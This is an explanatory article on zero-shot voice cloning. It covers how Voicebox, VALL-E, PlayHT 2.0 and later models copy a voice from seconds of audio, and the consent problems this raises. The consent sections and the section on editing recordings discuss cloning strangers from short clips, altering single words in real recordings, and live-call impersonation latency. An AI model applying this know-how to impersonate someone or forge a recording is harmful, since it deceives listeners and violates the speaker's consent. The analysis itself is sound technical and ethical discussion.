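# Zero-shot voice cloning: what models such as Voicebox and PlayHT 2.0 can copy from a short sample, and the problem of consent

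## What zero-shot voice cloning is, and why short samples raise a consent problem

Zero-shot voice cloning makes software speak in a particular person's voice from a short recording, often only a few seconds long, without retraining the software. It is called "zero-shot" because the model has had no training examples from that person. The user supplies a text and the recording, known as the reference sample (research papers usually call it the audio prompt), and the software reads the text aloud in something close to the recorded voice. The person whose voice it copies is the target speaker. The procedure doesn't require the user to be the target speaker, or even to have met them.

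Voicebox, a research model from Meta, and PlayHT 2.0, a commercial product from a start-up, appeared in 2023. Many hosted services and downloadable models can now also clone a voice from a short sample.

### How software turns text into speech

Voice cloning is a form of text-to-speech (TTS), which turns written text into speech. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025), Simon King, professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, describes the pipeline that most mature commercial systems share.

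Text processing comes first. It writes out numbers, symbols and abbreviations in full, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine", and resolves ambiguities such as whether "read" is in the present or past tense. The acoustic model then predicts what the speech should sound like. In many systems, its output is a mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how much energy the speech has in each frequency band at each moment. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform. Newer systems tend to produce audio tokens instead. Each token is an entry from a fixed codebook and represents a small slice of sound, so a model can predict speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts text. These systems usually use a decoder to turn the tokens into a waveform.

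Text processing cannot fully specify the speech that the acoustic model should produce. For example, a person can stress any of the three words in "I like apples". Older models learned an average of the possible renditions, which may not match anything a human would say. Current models are generative, so they produce one plausible rendition out of many. Voicebox does this by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data step by step, while PlayHT 2.0 predicts tokens.

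Zero-shot cloning grew out of attempts to deal with this ambiguity. During training, researchers gave the model the text and, as a hint, a compressed version of the speech it had to produce. When the model is used, that speech doesn't exist yet, so they had to supply another recording, and the model turned out to copy that recording's speaker. King thinks this was a happy accident.

### Hours, minutes, seconds

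The oldest method of copying a voice requires a lot of recorded speech. The first voices of Siri and Alexa came from systems that joined fragments of speech from a database. King says such a system needs a few tens of hours from a single speaker, normally a professional voice actor in a studio. Early neural systems needed nearly as much. Google's Tacotron 2, from 2018, typically needed tens of hours too, and it produced no intelligible speech when trained on only 24 minutes.

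Fine-tuning reduces the amount of recording needed. A developer takes a model that has already learned from many speakers and trains it a little further on the new one. When PlayHT announced its first model, it said that adding a speaker usually required at least 30 minutes of clean studio recording with phonetic annotations.

Zero-shot cloning copies a voice without retraining the model. The user supplies a short recording of the voice along with the text, and the next user can supply a recording of someone else. A few seconds are enough because the model has already been trained on many hours of other people's speech. VALL-E, a Microsoft model, was trained on about 50,000 hours, and PlayHT says it trained PlayHT 2.0 on more than a million.

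The figures that developers have given for the audio they need fell quickly:

| Year | System | Maker | Audio of the target speaker | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | VoCo | Adobe | about 20 minutes | shown on stage, never released |
| 2020 | 15.ai | a pseudonymous developer, "15" | 15 seconds | free website, offline from September 2022 |
| 2023 | VALL-E | Microsoft | 3 seconds | research model |
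| 2023 | Voicebox | Meta | 2 seconds | research model, withheld |
| 2023 | PlayHT 2.0 | PlayHT | 3 seconds | sold as a product, closed in 2025 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each gives a developer's own figure, at whatever quality that developer found acceptable. 15.ai differs from the others because its users chose from a list of fictional characters instead of uploading voices. Some of those voices came from lines that fans had trimmed and transcribed, and the fifteen seconds was its creator's statement of how little audio was enough. The Voicebox figure is from Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023); researchers more commonly work with three seconds. Still, the required samples have clearly become shorter. PlayHT's first model needed just under 30 seconds, and its successor, released eight months later, needed three.

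How short a sample a model accepts is no measure of how good the copy is. For that, researchers rely on a handful of scores. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers summarising how a voice sounds, and speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the reference sample, *a*, and that of the generated speech, *b*:

SIM = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Some organisations use speaker verification software to decide whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be, and this software can make the same comparison. Word error rate (WER) tests whether the speech is intelligible. A speech recogniser transcribes the speech, and the researcher divides the number of word errors by the number of words in the intended text. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating human listeners give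 on a scale of 1 to 5.

### Who made the two systems, and what became of PlayHT

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 but did not release the model or its code, citing the risk of misuse. PlayHT started in 2016 as a browser extension for listening to Medium articles, according to The Decoder's *AI powered text to speech tool PlayHT offers custom voice cloning*. ETCentric's *Meta Platforms Acquires Real-Time Voice Tech Startup PlayAI* names Mahmoud Felfel and Hammad Syed as its founders. By 2025 the company called itself PlayAI.

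In July of that year Meta bought it. The price is not public, and the 35 employees moved to Meta (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*). Meta had judged its own voice model too risky to release, but then acquired the makers of one that had been on general sale. heise online's *Next acquisition* made this connection and speculated that Meta's attitude had changed because other providers had not held back their models.

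The service then closed in stages. Kore.ai, which sells contact-centre software, gave its customers until 15 July 2025 to move to another voice provider (*Important Update*). Coyle (2025), at the audio company AudioStack, told users in *30th July 2025* that PlayHT's voices had already stopped working. The final date was 31 December 2025. An open-source project that had built on PlayHT announced that date beforehand in its release notes (NewReleases, *github pipecat-ai/pipecat v0.0.88*), and the cloud provider Groq lists the same day for the shutdown of the PlayAI speech models it had hosted (*Model Deprecation*). The software directory AlternativeTo, in *PlayAI*, records the website's banner: "We have shut down the service." According to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page the rival company ElevenLabs wrote to win over PlayHT's customers, those customers lost their cloned voices along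 with their accounts.

### Three different things to consent to

A speaker might agree to some of what happens to their voice and object to the rest, so "Did the speaker agree?" is more than one question.

One consent question is whether speakers agree to have their recordings included in the thousands of hours of speech used to train a model. Mostly, nobody asks them. King describes how companies use software to crawl YouTube, podcast feeds and audiobooks, extract the speech and transcribe it automatically. King adds that no one has properly analysed which speakers are in the large public datasets. Developers like to demonstrate their models with celebrity voices, but they do not check whether the celebrity was in the training data, which is highly likely. If so, the demonstration is not zero-shot, because the model has already trained on that voice.

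Consenting to have one's voice cloned is different from consenting to its use as training data. Cloning uses a recording of one identifiable person to reproduce that person's voice. A podcaster might not mind being one voice among a hundred thousand in a training set but still object strongly to being cloned. Zero-shot systems can imitate speakers they never trained on, so keeping one's recordings out of the training data gives no protection against being cloned.

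The consent problem also extends to what the clone says. A narrator who licenses a clone for a series of audiobooks has not agreed to voice a political advertisement. This problem is older than zero-shot cloning, since a studio-built TTS voice will also read whatever a customer types. But the voice actor in the studio dealt with the company and could at least try to write limits into a contract. A person cloned from a voicemail greeting has no contract and may not know that the clone exists.

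The usual safeguards cover these kinds of consent unevenly. A consent check is any step by which a service tests whether the target speaker agreed to be cloned, but it cannot by itself settle what the clone may say later. A watermark, a signal hidden in generated audio that software can later find, helps show that a recording is synthetic. So does a synthetic speech detector, a classifier that labels recordings as human or generated without relying on a watermark. Neither can establish whether the speaker agreed, because authorized and unauthorized clones may be identical as audio. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, no service is in a position to require a consent check.

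### Who needs a sample that short?

King remarks, in discussing zero-shot research, that any commercial use would require the target speaker's permission. But someone who can ask for permission can generally also ask for more audio, enough to fine-tune a model. On this view, a business acting properly seldom needs to clone a voice from only three seconds of audio.

The way companies sell cloning gives this some support. According to ElevenLabs, PlayHT wanted one to two hours of audio for a high-quality clone. ElevenLabs is a competitor and the figure suits its argument, but it fits King's account, in which a customer who cares about the result and has a willing speaker provides a long recording.

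King does not go on to ask who does benefit when the requirement drops from minutes of audio to seconds. The obvious answer is a user whose target speaker is not cooperating, because that user has to work with whatever audio exists. PlayHT's own publicity offers a mild example. To demonstrate its first model, PlayHT produced a podcast conversation between Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011 and so could not consent.

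That inference is too broad, though. Rogan has published thousands of hours of speech and Jobs left plenty of recordings, so VoCo, which needed twenty minutes of speech, would have been enough to clone their voices. Short samples newly expose private individuals, for whom a stranger might find only a voicemail greeting or a few sentences in somebody else's video.

The inference also has to account for willing speakers who benefit from cloning with a short sample. The best-known cases are medical. King reports that the term "voice cloning" probably comes from researchers who were making synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, and the company SpeakUnique now provides personalised voices to people who are going to lose their own. These speakers are fully cooperative and, given warning, can record for as long as their strength allows. The harder case is a person who has already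 lost the ability to speak, perhaps suddenly, and whose family has only old recordings. That person consents and really is short of audio, which is a serious exception to the inference, though a family's home videos will often run to more than three seconds.

Live translation is a less clear case. PlayHT advertised that its model could take a voice speaking one language and make it speak another with the original accent intact. Live translation has to start as soon as a caller begins talking, which leaves no time for a twenty-minute recording. But the sample is short only at the start of the call, since every further sentence adds to it, and a regular user could store a longer one in advance. Longer samples would also be possible for Meta's proposal to let visually impaired people hear written messages in the voices of the friends who sent them, since a friend who agrees to this can presumably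 record a minute of speech.

That leaves convenience. The journalist in TechRadar's *I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app* quickly copied their own voice with an app from PlayHT. Few people would read a script for half an hour to satisfy that sort of curiosity, or to correct one word in a recording. Across millions of users, the time saved is considerable, but most of it comes from not having to retrain a model for each new voice, and would remain if the reference sample had to be a minute long. Shortening the sample from a minute to three seconds saves a willing speaker only 57 seconds, but it also makes cloning possible for someone who has just a three-second clip of a stranger.

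## How Voicebox fills in missing speech

Voicebox learned to generate speech by filling gaps in recordings. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) blanked out part of each audiobook recording and trained a neural network to generate the missing part from any remaining audio and the full transcript, including the words in the gap. They call this task text-guided speech infilling. They blanked out all the audio in 30% of cases and a single stretch covering 70% to 100% of the recording in the rest.

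The transcript gives the words in the gap, but only the surrounding audio gives evidence of how they sound. It is a good guide, because an audiobook recording normally has one reader in one place. A network that does well at this task has therefore learned to copy a voice from one stretch of speech to another. Le and colleagues supplied no labels for speaker, emotion or background noise.

Cloning a voice is the same task, except that no speech was removed to make the gap. The software adds an empty stretch after the reference sample and adds the new sentence after the sample's transcript. The result has the same form as a training example, and the network fills the gap with the new sentence in the voice of the sample.

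### From text to frames

Voicebox works with phones, which are individual speech sounds, instead of letters. A program called a phonemizer converts the text into phones. A speech recogniser then works out when each phone starts and stops in the recording, a step called forced alignment. Voicebox divides audio into 100 frames per second, so a vowel lasting 90 milliseconds takes up nine frames, and the software repeats its label nine times. The result is a list with one label for every frame, including the frames in pauses.

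The new sentence has no audio to align, so a separate duration model predicts how many frames each of its phones should take, using the phone durations in the reference sample as a guide. Voicebox therefore copies the speaker's pace, though imperfectly. Le and colleagues tested this by hiding the second half of real recordings and correlating the predicted pace there with the actual pace of the first half. In real speech, the correlation between the two halves was 0.47. It was 0.35 for Voicebox's default duration model, which predicts a single length for each phone, and 0.26 for a model that ignored the first half. An alternative that samples from the plausible lengths reached 0.41, but a speech recogniser made more errors on its output.

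The audio model then generates a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. It takes in three sequences, lined up frame by frame: the phone labels, the visible audio (with zeros in the gap), and a noisy spectrogram that it gradually turns into speech. A vocoder called HiFi-GAN converts the finished spectrogram into a waveform.

Suppose a user supplies three seconds of reference audio and asks for a sentence that the duration model predicts will last five seconds. The sample takes up 300 frames, and the new speech takes up 500 hidden frames. With 80 values per frame, the audio model must produce 40,000 numbers, guided by the 24,000 in the sample.

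### From noise to speech

Voicebox produces those numbers by flow matching. During training, the software takes a real spectrogram, *x*₁, and a grid of random noise of the same size, *x*₀. It picks a random time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − (1 − σ)*t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real speech plus a trace of noise of size σ, typically 0.00001. In between, each value moves in a straight line at constant speed. Its velocity, which the network has to predict, is

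*u* = *x*₁ − (1 − σ) *x*₀

If one cell of the spectrogram has a noise value of −0.5 and a real value of 1.0, and σ is close enough to zero to ignore, then the mixture at *t* = 0.4 is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.1. The velocity is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.6 units of time adds 0.9, which brings the cell to its real value of 1.0.

The network receives the mixture, the time, the visible audio *x*_ctx and the phone labels *z*, and outputs a predicted velocity *v*. Training minimises the average squared error over the hidden frames:

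loss = average of ‖*m* ⊙ (*u* − *v*(*x*ₜ, *x*_ctx, *z*, *t*))‖²

Here *m* is 1 for hidden frames and 0 for visible ones, and ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell, so errors in the visible part don't count. In a smaller version of the model, ignoring those errors raised speaker similarity from 0.528 to 0.597 and barely changed the word error rate.

When the model is in use, there is no real spectrogram to aim at. The software starts from noise, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves a small step at that velocity, and repeats. It can't cover the whole distance in one step because many renditions of the sentence are possible at the start. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the velocities leading to them, so a single step would produce an averaged rendition, which is an old problem in text-to-speech. After a small step, the partly formed spectrogram fits fewer renditions,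 so the next prediction can be more specific.

To measure the effect of averaging, Le and colleagues trained a network to predict the spectrogram directly. Its speech was as intelligible as the flow-matching model's, with a word error rate of about 2% for both, but it sounded less like the speaker being copied, with a similarity score of 0.520 compared with 0.597.

By default, Voicebox takes 16 steps using the midpoint method. In each step, the software uses the network to compute a velocity, moves half a step, computes a second velocity there, and uses the second one for the whole step. The five-second sentence therefore takes 32 network evaluations, however many words it contains.

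Classifier-free guidance makes the output follow the text and the reference sample more closely. In 20% of training examples, Le and colleagues removed both, so the same network also learned to generate speech with nothing to go on. The software can then compute both velocities and exaggerate the difference between them:

guided velocity = (1 + α) × velocity with context − α × velocity without context

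If the two velocities for a cell are 1.5 and 1.0 and the guidance strength α is 0.7, the guided velocity is 1.7 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.85. Each evaluation now needs two passes through the network, so the five-second sentence takes 64 passes. With eight or more evaluations, stronger guidance improved speaker similarity. It also made the output less varied.

### Size, data and speed

Voicebox is small compared with chatbot models, with 330 million parameters in its audio model and 28 million in its English duration model. Le and colleagues trained one version on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and another on 50,000 hours of speech in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese, though over 90% of the multilingual data was English.

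Voicebox's developers also trained smaller models on fractions of the English data. The word error rate was already down to 2.3% with 60 hours of speech, and fell only to 2.05% with 60,000. Speaker similarity rose much more, from 0.151 with 60 hours to 0.417 with 600, 0.573 with 6,000 and 0.645 with 60,000. Each subset also had proportionally fewer speakers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more hours from that of more voices. Either way, the models needed far more audiobook recordings to imitate people outside the training set than to speak clearly.

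Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, an older method that also turns noise into data step by step. Le and colleagues compared three ways of training the same small model: flow matching along a straight path, flow matching along the curved path that diffusion models follow, and score matching, a standard way to train diffusion models. The table gives the word error rates after 150,000 training updates.

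| Training method | 4 evaluations | 8 evaluations | 16 evaluations | 32 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, straight path | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Flow matching, diffusion path | 11.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Score matching, diffusion path | 94.5% | 42.3% | 11.5% | 5.1% |

The straight path makes the largest difference when there are few evaluations, as expected, since long steps follow a straight line better than a curve. The comparison is less informative about how good diffusion could get, because the score-matching model was still improving quickly when training stopped. With 32 evaluations, its error rate fell from 73.3% after 50,000 updates to 17.4% after 100,000 and 5.1% at the end.

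The paper's abstract describes Voicebox as up to 20 times faster than VALL-E, which generates speech as a sequence of audio tokens. With two evaluations and no guidance, Voicebox took 0.31 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech, while Le and colleagues' own re-implementation of VALL-E took 6.2. But they found that using so few evaluations made the samples less varied and lower in quality. With 64 evaluations and no guidance, Voicebox was 4% slower than VALL-E. The default 32 evaluations take about as long with guidance, which doubles their number. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching figure for Voicebox of 0.64 seconds of computation per second of speech. Eight evaluations with guidance would be a reasonable compromise. If the time rises evenly with the number of evaluations, Voicebox would then be between three and four times as fast as VALL-E.

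### Changing a few words in a real recording

Voicebox can also fill a gap in the middle of a recording. To change a word there, the user edits the transcript. The software keeps the frames and durations of every phone that stays, and the duration model predicts lengths for the new ones. The audio model then fills the gap using the speech on both sides. VALL-E generates speech from left to right, using only what came before, so it can't join the end of an insertion smoothly to the speech that follows.

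Le and colleagues present this as a convenience for people who misspeak or whose recording picks up a sudden noise. In their test, noise drowned out half of each recording, and regenerating that half cut the word error rate from 41.2% to 2.0%. Voicebox took the words from a transcript the user supplied rather than recovering them from the noisy audio, and the original emphasis and tone were lost.

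Editing a recording poses a different risk from generating a whole clip. Suppose someone replaces one 0.4-second word in a ten-second recording of a meeting. The new word takes up 40 of the 1,000 frames, so 96% of the spectrogram comes from the real recording. The meeting took place, the speaker was there, and other people may remember most of the sentence. Someone who fabricates a whole clip has to invent an occasion for it, which the speaker may be able to show never happened, whereas the speaker in an edited clip can only dispute a word. The forger also doesn't need a separate reference sample, because the recording already contains one.

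It is also harder to say whether the speaker consented, since they may have agreed to the recording and even to its publication. Le and colleagues built a classifier to tell Voicebox's output from vocoded real speech, and it became less accurate as the generated share of a clip shrank.

### What Voicebox could not do

Le and colleagues trained Voicebox on people reading aloud, and they warn that it may not transfer well to conversation, which includes laughter and sounds like "um-hmm". Voicebox also depends on a phonemizer and an aligner. Many phonemizers look up each word separately, which causes mistakes in languages where pronunciation depends on neighbouring words, as in French liaison.

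Voicebox copies everything about the reference sample together, so a user cannot take the voice from one recording and the mood from another. If the only available clip of someone is angry, the clone will tend to sound angry. Voicebox and similar models also produce worse speech when the reference sample is noisy, according to *Advanced Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech for Background Removal and Preservation* (2025). This gives some protection to people whose voices exist only in poor recordings, although a clone meant for a phone call doesn't need studio quality.

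### What later models changed

Later systems dropped the aligner and the duration model first. *E2 TTS*, a Microsoft paper by Eskimez, Wang and colleagues (2024), replaced the phone labels with ordinary characters, followed by enough filler tokens to give one token per frame. In the earlier 800-frame example, a reference transcript of 45 characters and a new sentence of 75 would give an input of 120 characters and 680 fillers. The network learns where each character belongs as part of the infilling task.

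Eskimez and colleagues compared E2 TTS with their own re-implementation of Voicebox, trained on the same 50,000 hours. Speaker similarity was nearly the same, at 0.675 for E2 TTS and 0.667 for Voicebox, but listeners found E2 TTS more natural. They gave it −0.14 and Voicebox −0.78 on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means as natural as a real recording. One variant of E2 TTS needed no transcript of the reference sample, and its word error rate was still 2.0%. Microsoft had no plans to release the model, and its project page recommends that any real-world version include a way to ensure that the speaker approves.

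F5-TTS has the same basic design as Voicebox, but its makers released it. When Chen and colleagues trained a small version of E2 TTS on Mandarin, it got more than half the words wrong in 7% of test samples, and further training didn't help. In F5-TTS, they fixed this by processing the text through a few extra layers before combining it with the audio. They also replaced the duration model with simple arithmetic. If 45 characters took three seconds in the reference sample, 75 characters get five seconds.

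Another of their changes, Sway Sampling, concentrates the evaluations near the start, where the model determines which words go where. To test this, Chen and colleagues mixed a little of the reference speech into the starting noise and asked for a different sentence. The model repeated the words of the reference sample when the steps were evenly spaced, but produced the requested sentence with Sway Sampling.

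Meta announced in June 2023 that it was withholding Voicebox, but its paper explained the method in enough detail for Eskimez and colleagues to rebuild it. Chen and colleagues published their code and trained parameters in October 2024, so withholding Voicebox delayed public access to this kind of cloning by only sixteen months.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation these models need. *ZipVoice* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Xiaomi with 123 million parameters, about a third as many as F5-TTS. The researchers used distillation, training a new copy of the model to do in one evaluation what the original does in two guided steps. The copy therefore needs fewer evaluations and no second pass for guidance. With four evaluations, it generates ten seconds of speech in about an eighth of a second on a graphics processor. On a single CPU thread it takes 12 seconds,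 while F5-TTS takes over six minutes. Speaker similarity on an English test set fell only from 0.697 to 0.679 after distillation. Zhu and colleagues released this model as well.

Getting down to a single evaluation is harder, partly because these models no longer have a duration model. When Zhu and colleagues trained ZipVoice on a smaller dataset of 585 hours, the distilled model had a word error rate of 1.7% with four evaluations, but 18.8% with one. They attribute this to the lack of explicit durations, plausibly because a single evaluation with the timing still open averages over renditions in which the same word falls at different moments, which blurs the words. *OZSpeech* (Huynh-Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gets down to a single step by bringing back a duration predictor and starting from a learned rough draft instead of noise. *DSFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation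 to reach one step with several existing designs.

Other projects address the restriction to read speech. *ZipVoice-Dialog* (2025) extends infilling to spoken dialogue, and *Alignment-Free Text-Audiobox for Voice Dubbing and Full-Duplex Dialogue Synthesis* (2026) still uses the flow-matching path described above. Control over emotion has developed more slowly. Chen and colleagues list the lack of fine emotional control among the limitations of F5-TTS.

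Infilling models can also improve after their release. In *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models*, Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues (2026) found a weakness that follows from the masked loss. Training ignores errors in the visible frames, but in these models the software moves those frames from noise towards speech along with the rest, and they drift from their correct values. Those values are known at every step because the reference sample and the starting noise are both known, so Zadorozhnyy and colleagues overwrite the drifting frames with them before each evaluation. This raised the speaker similarity of F5-TTS on an English test set from 0.664 to 0.685, with no retraining and no extra evaluations. People who have already downloaded the model can therefore make its clones slightly closer by changing only the code that runs it.

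## How PlayHT 2.0 and other token-based models continue a voice

Token-based models generate speech from beginning to end, whereas Voicebox fixes the length of a sentence in advance and generates all of it together. The software presents the reference sample as the opening of a recording, and the model predicts what comes next, one small slice of sound at a time. Like Voicebox, it continues in the same voice because its training recordings rarely change speaker halfway through.

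PlayHT 2.0 is a token-based model, but PlayHT published only an outline of how it works. Microsoft described VALL-E in enough detail for others to rebuild it, so VALL-E is the better place to start.

### Turning sound into tokens

A language model predicts one item at a time, and raw audio has too many items. At 24,000 samples per second, a five-second sentence would take 120,000 predictions, each with 65,536 possible values. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) shortened the sequence with EnCodec, a neural audio codec that compresses audio for transmission and then reconstructs it. EnCodec divides each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight audio tokens, one from each of eight codebooks with 1,024 entries apiece.

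Each codebook corrects the error left by the ones before it. Suppose a frame were a single number, 7.36, and the first codebook held whole numbers, the second tenths and the third hundredths. The closest entries would be 7, 0.4 and −0.04, which add up to 7.36. Real frames and codebook entries are long lists of numbers, but the procedure is the same. The early tokens carry the main features of the sound, including much of the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail.

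A three-second sample therefore becomes 225 frames and 1,800 tokens, which are all the information VALL-E receives about the target speaker's voice. Each token identifies one of 1,024 entries and takes 10 bits, so the whole sample takes up 2,250 bytes, about as much as a page of plain text.

### How VALL-E continues a recording

VALL-E uses two networks. The first predicts the tokens of the first codebook in order, each one depending on the text and on every token before it:

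p(*c*₁, …, *c*ₜ) = p(*c*₁ | *s*, *x*) × p(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *s*, *x*) × … × p(*c*ₜ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁, *s*, *x*)

Here *s* stands for the sample's own first-codebook tokens and *x* for the phones of the text. The second network then fills in the other seven codebooks one at a time, predicting all frames of each codebook at once. A five-second sentence has 375 frames, so it takes 375 steps in the first network and seven passes through the second. Predicting all the tokens one after another would take 3,000 steps.

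Wang and colleagues cut audiobook recordings into stretches of 10 to 20 seconds and trained the first network to predict each token from the ones before it. Every opening therefore served as a sample for the rest of its stretch, and the training included no separate cloning exercise. To clone a voice, the software puts the sample's transcript before the new sentence and supplies the sample's tokens as if the network had already generated them. The network then continues by generating tokens for the new sentence.

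Wang and colleagues tested how much each network contributes to the copy by withholding the sample from the first network but still giving it to the second. Speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9%. The second network evidently can't restore a voice that the first didn't capture.

King doubts that VALL-E learns anything new from the sample. Its published demonstrations fail to reproduce Scottish accents, for example, and King thinks the model can probably only produce voices like those in its training data. If so, the three-second sample selects a voice from the range the model already has. Wang and colleagues partly agree, saying that the audiobooks they trained it on don't cover everyone's voice, especially those of speakers with accents.

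### Skipped words, loops and false endings

Voicebox receives a phone label for every frame, which makes it hard for the model to leave out a word. VALL-E has no such labels and must infer its place in the text as it generates speech. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E sometimes missed, repeated or slurred words. It must also predict when to stop, and King reports that models of this type sometimes stop before the end of the text or add speech-like sounds after it. Infilling models that dropped the labels, such as E2 TTS, lost some of the stability that the labels provide.

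Choosing each token also causes problems. The network gives a probability for each of the 1,024 entries, and the software picks one. If it always picks the most likely entry, VALL-E tends to produce endless silence. If it draws only from the few most likely, the speech can get stuck in a loop. If it draws from all of them, unlikely tokens make the output unstable.

*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined two of these methods. The software first draws from the most likely tokens. If the chosen token appears more than once in the last ten, the software draws again from all possible tokens. This cut the word error rate from 3.1% to 1.5%. VALL-E 2 can also predict first-codebook tokens in groups. Predicting them in pairs halved the number of steps without adding errors, but groups of eight raised the error rate to 4.2% and made the voice less similar. Microsoft had no plans to release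 this model either.

Someone who only wants a recorded clip can work around the instability by generating several versions and keeping the best. Choosing from five attempts cut the original VALL-E's error rate to 0.8%. A live conversation leaves no time for this, so reliability on the first attempt matters more.

### What PlayHT disclosed about 2.0

PlayHT described three components. A large language model takes a transcript and "some clues about a specific speaker", and predicts what PlayHT calls MEL tokens, a compact code for the sound. A decoder expands these tokens into a fuller representation, which a vocoder turns into a waveform.

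PlayHT trained PlayHT 2.0 on more than a million hours of speech in several languages and made it ten times larger than PlayHT 1.0. The company attributed the earlier model's weaknesses, including poor zero-shot cloning, to its architecture, a small dataset and too little variety among the speakers. This fits the Voicebox experiments, in which speaker similarity kept rising as the training data grew.

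The announcement gives no parameter count for either model, so the size of PlayHT 2.0 can't be calculated from "ten times larger". It also doesn't specify the type of decoder or the number of tokens per second. The speaker clues could be the sample's own tokens, as in VALL-E, or a speaker embedding, in which case PlayHT 2.0 would be imitating the sample without continuing it.

PlayHT also did not say where the speech came from, which matters most for the consent of the people who supplied it. VALL-E's 60,000 hours came from LibriVox, a public collection of audiobooks read by volunteers, and include about 7,000 speakers. (King's lower figure of 50,000 hours refers to a later publication on VALL-E.) The volunteers agreed to publish their recordings, though not necessarily to have them train a voice-cloning model, and outsiders can look up what the collection contains. PlayHT's dataset was more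 than sixteen times as large, with at least a million hours of speech.

King writes that collecting more than about 10,000 hours of speech invariably means scraping it from online sources. If PlayHT did the same, most of the speakers were probably never asked for permission. This is an inference from industry practice, and PlayHT could have licensed some or all of the recordings. A podcaster who wanted to object could not tell from the announcement how PlayHT got the recordings or whether their own voice was included.

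### Fast enough for a live call

PlayHT said that 2.0 could generate speech in less than 800 milliseconds and listed phone calls among its uses. According to PlayHT, a later, faster version called PlayHT 2.0 Turbo started sending audio about 70 milliseconds after receiving text. Because of network delays, users typically received the audio after 200 to 400 milliseconds, although PlayHT promised less than 300 in its headline. Turbo could also take in a chatbot's reply while the chatbot was still generating it. PlayHT suggested using Turbo for customer support and sales calls.

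Generating a message in advance can take any amount of time, but a recording can't answer questions. On a live call, a chatbot or a person typing has to produce each reply, and the model has to speak it in the cloned voice before the silence becomes awkward. Once the delay is a fraction of a second, the person who picked up can ask something unexpected and hear the reply in a voice they know.

For this purpose, the delay before the first sound matters more than the time needed to generate the whole sentence. A standard infilling model such as Voicebox refines every part of the sentence together, so no audio is ready until the whole sentence is. A token-based model can start playing audio after a few tokens and generate the rest during playback, as long as it generates speech faster than people speak. The published version of VALL-E can't do this because its second network processes the whole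 sentence and can't start until the first network finishes.

Developers can adapt a left-to-right model for editing by moving the missing stretch to the end of the sequence, so that the model can use the speech from both sides of the gap to fill it. King cites VoiceCraft as a token model that learned to edit recordings from suitably arranged training data.

Besides text-to-speech, a copied voice can be used on a call through voice conversion, in which a person speaks and software changes their voice into the target speaker's. King cites one system with a reported delay of 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and another with a reported delay of 71 milliseconds. The impostor's timing and intonation largely carry over, so the result depends partly on how well the impostor can act.

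### Separating the words from the voice

By 2024, developers were combining the two families, using a token model to determine what is said and when, and a flow-matching decoder to produce the sound. *CosyVoice* (2024) began an Alibaba series of these hybrids, and *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the design for live use.

CosyVoice 2 uses a single codebook of 6,561 entries and only 25 tokens per second, so a three-second sample becomes 75 tokens instead of 1,800. Such a short code can't hold everything about a voice, and Du and colleagues didn't intend it to. They took the tokens from the middle of a speech recogniser, which keeps the information needed to identify the words and discards most of what distinguishes one speaker from another. When they trained a classifier to identify speakers from these tokens, the training did not converge.

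The language model, which Du and colleagues adapted from a small text model, continues the sample's tokens and copies features such as accent, rhythm and emotion. The decoder then uses the predicted tokens, a speaker embedding and the sample's spectrogram to fill in the spectrogram of the new speech. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) likens this step to Voicebox. The main difference is that the decoder works from tokens instead of phone labels. The two networks' roles are nearly the reverse of those in VALL-E, where the first network was essential to the voice. Removing the speaker embedding from CosyVoice 2's language model reduced word errors and left speaker similarity almost unchanged.

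For live use, the language model alternates between taking in five text tokens and producing 15 speech tokens, which represent 0.6 seconds of sound. The decoder and vocoder then turn this chunk into audio while the language model starts on the next. The delay before the first sound is

delay = 15 × (*d*_lm + *d*_fm + *d*_voc)

where the three terms are the times the language model, the flow-matching decoder and the vocoder need per token. If they add up to 10 milliseconds, the clone starts speaking after 150. A chatbot adds the time it takes to write the first five text tokens, however long its full answer will be. Du and colleagues found that working in chunks made almost no difference on ordinary text. On deliberately difficult sentences, the error rate rose from 6.8% to 8.1%.

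The tokenizer in the next version, *CosyVoice 3* (2025), learned to recognise emotions, languages, background sounds and characteristics of the speaker as well as words, so its tokens hold more information. *PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba team, reuses this tokenizer but does not continue the sample's tokens, because that works less well when the sample is noisy or very short. Instead, it compresses the sample into 32 vectors describing the speaking style, plus a speaker embedding. During training, the style vectors and embedding always came from a different recording of the same person, so the model could not rely on the words in the sample.

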